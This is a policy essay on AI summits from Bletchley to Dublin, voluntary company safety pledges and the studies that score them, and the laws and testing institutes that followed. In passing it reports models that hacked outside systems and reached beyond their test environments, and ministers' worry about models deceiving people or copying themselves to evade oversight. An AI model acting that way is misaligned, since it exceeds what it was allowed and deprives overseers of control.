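The governments at Bletchley accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories agreed to identify risks together, develop their own policies and meet again, but they did not promise any rules.

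Participants also discussed tougher ideas, which they agreed to take up at later summits. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need legal force. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, that governments should test models during training, and that any AI used in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Outsiders can use the chair's summary to check whether the next summits take up these ideas.

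Some of this moved forward in Seoul. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that organisers asked a limited number of participants to report on how they were meeting their Bletchley commitments, much as the nuclear summits had done. In a statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU said severe risks could come from models that could meaningfully help somebody build chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France.

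China had signed at Bletchley but signed neither of the Seoul texts. Brazil and Ireland were also missing from the ministers' list.

The Paris text contains no thresholds or proposals for them. It praises the earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and mentions risk only once, in a sentence about the integrity of information. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final version was identical to a draft the publication had leaked the week before. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the Delhi text.

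The investment announced at summits grew as their language on danger shrank. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a €200 billion fund. At Delhi, Nolan's article put the figure at $200 billion, while India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China*. These totals don't show how much companies would have invested anyway. A company has good reason to delay announcing a data centre until it can do so beside a prime minister, so a summit can appear to produce investment that companies had already planned.

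| Summit | Governments behind the text | Severe risks in the text | Announced around the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Potential for "catastrophic" harm | Plan for testing models, a scientific report, £80 million for AI in development |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers), without China | Weapons and loss of oversight, with thresholds to follow | Safety commitments by companies |
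| Paris, February 2025 | Many countries, without the US or UK | None | €109 billion for France, €200 billion for Europe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US and China | None | $200 billion or more for India |

The most specific text came from a fairly small group without China, and the vaguest came from the largest group. Four summits are too few to show a rule, and the political mood changed over the same period. But this pattern is what we would expect if each additional government that signs gets a chance to remove something.

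### The crowded calendar of 2026

Delhi was the first big AI meeting of 2026, and others followed in the summer. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers the summer meetings, combining a factual briefing with an account of a private discussion among unnamed experts and officials.

In June, France hosted the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, at Évian. It invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders, which had not happened at a G7 before. The leaders adopted nine declarations. One called for AI systems suited to the user's age and for common action against AI-generated sexual images of children. In May the G7's digital ministers had updated a useful framework under which AI companies report on their own safety practices, but the leaders' texts did not mention it.

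The United Nations then held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The briefing describes it as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. La Télé reported several thousand people from more than 170 countries, so the figure of 193 probably includes states that could have attended but did not. The organisers had consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

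The AI for Good summit opened in the same city on the second day of the dialogue. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) reported a record number of visitors. A new commission of about 44 presidents, UN officials and company executives held its first meeting there and made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority.

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference came next, in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Ten days before it opened, Chinese officials announced that it would have more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and more than 300 product debuts. These figures all measure the size of the event. The conference also produced an action plan covering eight areas and an agreement by 29 countries to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the private discussion noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and described the organisation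 as more of "an optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They thought that China had done more for other countries' AI by releasing open models, which anyone can download, than by diplomacy.

American officials also kept count at a June summit in Washington on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, where 35 countries issued a joint statement and the number of members rose to 24. Several participants wondered what the initiative had to offer, since it had no public plan. Less than a week later, the State Department invited applications for grants of $1 million to $50 million, starting with a trial in Panama's ports of a system for tracking and speeding up shipments. The grants give members work to do but don't address the dangers of AI.

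| Event in 2026 | Results reported as counts | Something outsiders could check later |
|---|---|---|
| G7, Évian, June | Nine declarations | Whether members adopt common protections for children |
| Pax Silica, Washington, June | 35 countries behind a statement, 24 members | Whether the Panama trial works |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | 193 states, over 1,500 submissions | Whether the 2027 session uses the next scientific report |
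| AI for Good, Geneva, July | Record attendance, a commission of about 44 | Whether the number of people offline falls |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | 1,400 guests, 140 forums, 300 debuts, 29 signatories | Whether the new organisation opens and helps its members |
| International AI Summit, Dublin, October | One incubator, one cabinet subcommittee, one declaration | Whether the subcommittee decides anything |

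Counting guests is harmless when somebody also checks the results. The danger is that the counts are ready on the day of the summit, when journalists are writing about it, while the results take years. When participants in the private discussion named the summer's successes, their examples included a European technical standard that will help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A standards committee had approved it without needing a summit.

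So many meetings also compete for the same people. A small country's only AI expert could have spent most of July at meetings in Geneva and Shanghai. Economists' models of competing tasks would predict this strain, although nobody seems to have measured it.

### Agreements without a text

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the leaders with the most influence over AI, have published less than other leaders about what they agreed. After they met in May 2026, Trump told reporters that they had talked about possibly working together on guardrails for AI. Asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi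 Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. The two countries issued no joint statement on any subject, which CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* describes as the norm in recent years.

After another summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported that month. In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

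An unwritten understanding suits a leader who wants credit without an obligation, since there is no written commitment to break. It may also suit two rivals who intend to keep it, because neither has to defend a concession at home. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart until something goes wrong. The incident channel is the more promising of these results because it is possible to check whether officials use it.

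### The case against Paris and Dublin

Critics of the Paris summit had expected it to continue the work of Bletchley and Seoul. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers cut risk out rather than just giving it a lower priority. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, in a back room. Speakers in the opening session told delegates that existential risk was science fiction, and they also said fairly little about harms that had already occurred.

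Transformer's article is harsher, calling the summit a showcase for French industry and a "pantomime of progress". It points out that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had co-founded Mistral, the most heavily promoted start-up. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the text's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

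These critics' strongest point is that ministers in Seoul had named Paris as the occasion for proposals on severe risks, but the Paris text contained none and didn't explain why. That criticism holds whatever one's priorities. The critics all thought extreme risks mattered most, though, so they were bound to dislike a summit about something else. A delegate who cared about jobs or electricity might have judged it more kindly, since the text promised a network of observatories on AI and work and an observatory on energy.

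The criticism of Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin is simpler. Several people who attended told Carolan (2026) they assumed it was mostly "a national branding exercise". The Irish government organised the summit on 14 October 2026 as a flagship event of its six-month EU Council presidency. Carolan's *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* describes smoke machines, a dance routine with live drumming, and a programme dominated by technology executives. The government launched a start-up incubator, a cabinet subcommittee and a "Dublin Declaration" on trusted, safe and sovereign AI.

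That is a guess by unnamed guests, but the organisers were fairly open about the aim. They billed the event as a showcase for innovation and for Europe's competitiveness, so the government was not pretending to do something other than advertise its country. The declaration is easier to criticise as pretence, because describing it as a vision for "safe" AI suggests a protection that the event did not provide. The state's presidency budget contributed €341,000, and the government did not disclose what two other agencies paid.

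Dublin also offers a small piece of evidence that publicity can help critics. Irish lawmakers, who could object only because they knew about the meeting, complained to the responsible minister at a committee hearing that the programme had no one to speak for workers. A few weeks later, the organisers added a union representative.

### What a summit can do

Defenders of summits can point to deadlines, contacts, wider membership and a common vocabulary. The evidence for each is uneven.

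The summit series does fairly well on deadlines. Besides the rush of publications before Bletchley, 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before Paris, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker that found mixed results. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, sees the series as the central venue for international work on AI governance and reports recommendations to make it more permanent. ITU has some stake in the matter because it runs the AI for Good summit, but a permanent staff could keep a list of promises and read it out at the next meeting, which the rotating hosts have not done.

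Some of the evidence that summits bring people into contact comes from critics. Ó hÉigeartaigh praises Britain and France for getting the United States and China to the same events, and notes that Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on AI risk. Even the improvised hotel sessions support this defence of summits, because so many specialists could meet at short notice only if they were already in town. The results of those conversations are mostly unknown, and people who enjoy conferences tend to overrate them.

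Participation has widened. Three African countries signed at Bletchley and twelve at Delhi, the first summit of the series held in the Global South (mostly poorer countries outside Europe and North America). Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the UN dialogue was the first real chance for these countries' governments to shape AI governance. Others found the dialogue abstract and noted that it has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

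Including more governments also changes what a summit is about. In the UN consultations, only governments ranked capacity-building (developing the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A minister from a country with few data centres may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of a model somebody else is building. So part of the move away from extreme risks, at least at Delhi, probably reflects what most governments want.

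Shared language has some of the best evidence of the four defences, though it sounds like the weakest. Participants in the same discussion reported that Chinese AI law now uses the risk categories of the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk), and that this is driving work to track such risks. Countries that define an incident in the same way can compare incidents. A declaration alone was not enough to create this shared language, because scientists had to write the reports, but governments had agreed on the first report at a summit.

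### Rivalry, elections and the thin texts

Most of the features described so far fit the idea that officials want to be seen acting, but that idea explains less well why the summits moved away from safety. A government that wanted to reassure worried voters would have kept holding safety summits. Polls in 2025 showed large American majorities in favour of rules for AI, yet the American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that year, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and used the event to show action on growth instead.

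Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, offers a different explanation. Kraus lists the change from President Biden to President Trump first, followed by competition with China, pressure from industry and AI's growing commercial success. Kraus found the same retreat elsewhere. The G7 produced a detailed code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but in 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

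The American signatures support this account well. Under Biden, the United States signed the Seoul texts, which discussed weapons and loss of oversight. Under Trump, it rejected the Paris text, which mentioned the UN, gender equality and sustainable development. It then accepted the Delhi text, which mentions none of these and stresses national sovereignty. A change in the government's beliefs predicts this pattern, which a general wish to look busy would not.

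France fits less well, as Kraus acknowledges. Macron was president throughout, and France's shift began before Trump's return. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Mistral had since been founded, and Cédric O warned that compliance costs could kill it. This looks more like the result of industry influence, or simply of Macron wanting a French AI champion.

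France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley declaration on catastrophic harm at about the time they were resisting binding rules on the same kind of model. All three may have thought that voluntary measures were enough. But they could sign because doing so required nothing of them, and someone who read only the declaration could not have known their position in Brussels.

Rivalry between the United States and China is a weaker explanation for the lack of binding agreements than people often assume. Both signed the non-binding texts at Bletchley and Delhi, but other countries did not reach a stricter agreement among themselves at any of the four summits. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two rivals may have signed only what could not hurt them, and smaller countries may see little point in regulating companies based elsewhere. Still, participants in the July discussion agreed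 that American engagement would improve the chances of progress in any forum, and they expected little from the UN General Assembly unless the two powers cooperated on particular issues.

The evidence supports both accounts because they explain different things. Changes of government, industry pressure and the priorities of poorer states explain what the texts include and omit. The rewards for visible activity explain why governments hold summits when they can agree on so little, why the host prefers 91 signatures to 20 firm promises, and why investments worth billions of dollars are announced in the same week. These causes also reinforce each other, because a host willing to accept fewer signatories would have less need to give way to the most reluctant government.

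### The next summit

The Swiss government is still leaving the framework of its summit open so that it can respond to developments, and is inviting organisations to hold preparatory events under the name "Road to Geneva", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit will take place 16 months after the one in Delhi, whereas Seoul followed Bletchley by about six months, even though AI is improving much faster now than it was then.

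Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, writes in *Parldigi direkt* that the summit must leave behind more than a group photo (Andrey, 2026). He wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and for banks too important to fail. He also wants independent capacity to test models, which companies now largely check themselves. He suggests that Switzerland's existing institute for testing cybersecurity could do this for AI, and that Geneva could become the place where governments negotiate rules for the most critical systems, as Basel is for banks.

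A parliament can fund these proposals, and outsiders can check them. Members from every party group have backed a motion asking for that level of ambition and the funding it requires. Andrey reports that the government, after some hesitation, has recommended accepting the motion. Any work left unfinished in Geneva will pass to the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo.

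## Whether companies keep the pledges governments announce

A government can get a pledge from AI companies much faster than it can pass a law. President Biden met the heads of four companies in May 2023, and on 21 July seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Trump's accord of 29 September 2026 took roughly a week. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, circulated a draft, and signed it the following Tuesday with leaders of five other companies, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

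### What each side gets

A pledge needs no vote in the legislature, and a company that objects can decline to sign. The 2026 accord also came at a useful time for the government. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump answered reporters' questions for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him, and described the accord as "almost like a constitution".

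A company that signs earns goodwill from officials who could regulate it, and can still decide what its promise means in practice. It may even get to write the text. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, though two of them said administration officials and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had helped shape it. This is more direct evidence of industry influence than we have for any of the summit declarations.

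Companies also have a more respectable reason to want a pledge. A company that spends longer on testing than its rivals may lose customers to them, so it benefits if they all promise the same precautions. Zuckerberg described the accord as something "that the whole industry could come to". But a pledge protects the careful company only if it can check whether its rivals comply, and most pledges provide no way to do so.

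The table compares four pledges. Additionality is the part of a commitment that goes beyond what the signatory was already doing or had already promised.

| Pledge | Companies | Main duties | Deadline | Checking | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, share information on risks, protect models from theft, label AI content, publish reports | None | None | Hard to tell |
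| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with limits on risk | The Paris summit, February 2025 | Outside researchers only | Large for companies without a framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 | An auditor hired by the company | Partial |
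| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | At least 6 helped to draft them | None specific | None | None | Impossible to measure |

### The White House commitments of 2023

The 2023 pledge had eight commitments. Besides the duties in the table, companies promised to research the risks to society, use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses. The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could sign it without changing the products it already sold.

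*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled by discussion. The team called this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so small differences between companies mean little.

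The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, got 13%. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir, a data company, gets no marks or full marks.

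The companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average score of 92%. But only half of them made models that produce images or sound, and many of the others got the points automatically. Leaving out this commitment lowers the overall average to about 47%.

None of this shows what the companies would have done without the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would surely have done anyway to advertise them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge did more to attract companies that were already careful than to change how companies behaved.

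The pledge may have had more effect on cooperation between companies. Signatories promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, the same month. They presumably planned it while negotiating with the White House, so it is hard to say whether the pledge prompted the forum or the forum prompted the pledge. But by the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

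### What public documents can show

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others in private. Secrecy is most defensible for the security of model weights, since a detailed description of the protections would help someone trying to steal them. But for each indicator on weight security, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

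High scores can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined what protecting children required. Companies' accounts of their own compliance were even less reliable. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws but didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

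The documents can leave out a lot, as OpenAI's case shows. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times revealed on the day of the 2026 accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 83%, which covers the period to the end of 2024, but nobody could have learned about the warnings from the kind of material the study scored. OpenAI missed five indicators, including giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority, which only Google and the start-up Inflection met.

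Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing a pledge, describing what they have done about each commitment. This would help with missing documents, but much less with a company that omits its own staff's warnings, because only somebody with access to the company could find them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Each company that signed at Seoul promised to publish, by a set date, a framework describing how it assesses its models, the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

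A company gives up nothing by keeping that last promise until it has a valuable model that fails its own test. Keeping the promise then would be a costly signal, an action that shows real intent because an insincere company would find it too expensive.

Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), although the deadline had passed in February. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other five are not Chinese, so rivalry between the United States and China doesn't explain why they hadn't published. A 60% success rate is unimpressive for a promise that only required companies to write and publish a document.

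Seoul did more than the White House pledge, though, to prompt companies to do things they weren't already doing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of Britain's approach to AI regulation, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. So as many as nine of the 12 companies that published a framework did so after signing. Some might have written one anyway, because lawmakers in California and Brussels were working on rules for the same companies, but a deadline probably helped.

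*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) then graded the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

Holding a new industry to standards that aviation developed over decades is a little unfair, so comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

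The frameworks were weak on the central promise made at Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. Several companies measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

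These grades are for what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks, and argues that companies should hire an independent reviewer to check.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord takes up that idea. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps for companies that train and release the most capable models:

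1. Monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and ensure that they don't hack other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive everyone's reports.

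Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed, though both had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges. The clause on hacking addressed recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached beyond their test environments.

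Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised to. All six companies had signed at least one earlier pledge, and the 2023 commitments included testing by outside experts for biological and cyber risks. Wang and colleagues' study covered five of the six, all of which had published evidence of both internal and external testing by the end of 2024. By 2025, Anthropic had also promised to commission outside reviews of whether it was following its framework.

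The last three steps look newer for most of the companies. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded got no marks for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic's described in detail an executive responsible for risk. The median company also trailed furthest behind the best practice among its peers on governance, scoring 20% against 75%. The accord concentrates on an area where the frameworks were weak and other industries know what to do, so it could add quite a lot if companies carry it out.

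The accord's supporters disagree about how much it settles. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

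Critics mostly object to relying on the companies. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much, citing the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

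Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the more practical objection that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit, and still claim to have kept its promise. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so strict rules on who may audit would be good for her business. But the gap she describes is real, and harder to excuse than the vagueness of 2023. Governments knew little then about how to test AI models well, whereas accountants have had rules on independence for decades.

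Trump called the accord "morally binding", promised to name someone to oversee it within days, and suggested a committee of about ten people. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which gives the accord some oversight (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan), but the accord contains no penalties.

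The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chairman helps lead the task force, could perhaps enforce these pledges. The FTC has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deceiving customers, and it might treat a broken safety promise the same way. It is unclear whether it would do so against companies that the president has just praised.

No auditor had been publicly named by early December. The reports on the deadlines agreed on 3 December, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's, mention none. Companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. They will write the standards due in January themselves, and they only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of that month.

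The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, so they could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined anything. A published report with findings that embarrassed the company would be much better evidence that the system worked than the hiring of an auditor.

The day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. This was a single decision, and the company may have had other reasons for it, but it is more informative than signing the accord because holding back a product, unlike signing, costs money.

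### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published ten principles from the meeting. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon worked on them, along with people from government, universities and charities. Helping to draft the principles did not in itself commit the companies to following them.

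The principles include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", sharing its benefits and burdens fairly, and keeping humans accountable where the stakes are highest. Ditchley did not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). It would be hard to prove whether a company had kept or broken such principles. The drafting talks were confidential, so outsiders can't compare versions to see whether companies removed anything.

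The King has no power to regulate anyone, so a statement of values may be the most he can offer. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, who attended the launch, can do more. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to reach a global agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles may be useful preparation if that agreement sets deadlines and includes a way to check compliance.

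Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation". Governments might regulate his company, so he has an interest in that view. But he also said that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent". DeepMind could show that he meant it by publishing what it spends on such research now and then spending ten times as much, which would be expensive and easy for outsiders to check.

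### Do pledges become laws?

Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that a pledge is a first draft of a law, and the texts give them some support. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the White House promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation alongside them. The 2026 accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

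Several of the promised practices have in fact become legal duties, though mostly not in the place where companies promised them.

| Practice | Where companies promised it | Where it has become a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers and protect them from theft | White House, 2023 | EU, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Tell the government about risks | White House, 2023, in general terms | California, incident reports within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours |
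| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California and New York |
| Follow the framework | Seoul, 2024 | California, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Hire an outside auditor | White House, 2026 | Illinois, every year from 2028 |

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

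Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to test and protect the riskiest general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, like a pledge, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act.

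California has gone furthest in making companies keep their own promises, because the state can fine a company for breaking the framework it wrote. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a firm limit is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may consider" a pause. Even the Seoul promise not to release a model that is too dangerous is binding under this part of the law only if the company wrote it into its framework. Regulators can reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for frameworks, as the EU's code does.

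The laws also include measures that companies hadn't volunteered. SB 53, for instance, protects whistleblowers, which none of the four pledges does. This protection might have mattered to the OpenAI staff whose warnings went unheeded.

Showing that the pledges caused the laws is much harder, and the dates are evidence against it. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, two months before companies promised audits at the White House. In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required developers to write safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it. In 2022, before any of the four pledges existed, France proposed bringing general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

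The White House negotiated two of the pledges, but Congress has not turned either into a general safety law for advanced models. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws instead. If a pledge were normally the first stage of lawmaking, we would expect the government that obtained it to pass the law.

The Biden administration issued the executive order it had promised, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, but the government has since rescinded it. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments when that happened. In one sense the commitments were more durable than the order, though a pledge can easily survive a change of president when nobody has to enforce it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets national security agencies examine the models most capable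 of cyberattacks before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the government has no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Pledges probably helped the laws more modestly, by making them easier to write and accept. Three leading companies had safety frameworks before Seoul, and 12 companies had them by late 2025. Legislators could therefore require a document that much of the industry had already shown it could produce, and companies had less reason to call the requirement impractical. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the three original frameworks might have been enough of a model on their own. Interviews with the legislators and their staff could test it.

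The 2026 accord could help in the same way even though Illinois acted first. If the companies' auditors start work early in 2027, they will have about a year to learn how to audit an AI developer before Illinois requires such audits. Other states could then copy the methods that worked, if the companies let the auditors publish them.

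## What AI summits left behind in staff, budgets and tests

The outside auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will work for those companies, but some governments employ their own testers. The best-known group, Britain's AI Security Institute, took its present form at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Its staff were still testing models three years after the summit, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that visible activity replaces effective action.

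### A taskforce with a new name

The work began before the summit. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, about six weeks before Rishi Sunak said he would host a summit. The taskforce became the institute at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, the official biography of its former head of safety. Henry de Zoete, then the prime minister's AI adviser, led Britain's work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he returned as the institute's director in August 2026.

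The AI Security Institute hired quickly for a government body. Its progress reports show that 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024, and that the technical team had passed 30 by May. The institute now puts the figure at more than 100. Some senior staff came from the companies whose models they test, including the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who previously led a team at OpenAI. They bring knowledge that civil servants rarely have, but they may also know the people they are checking.

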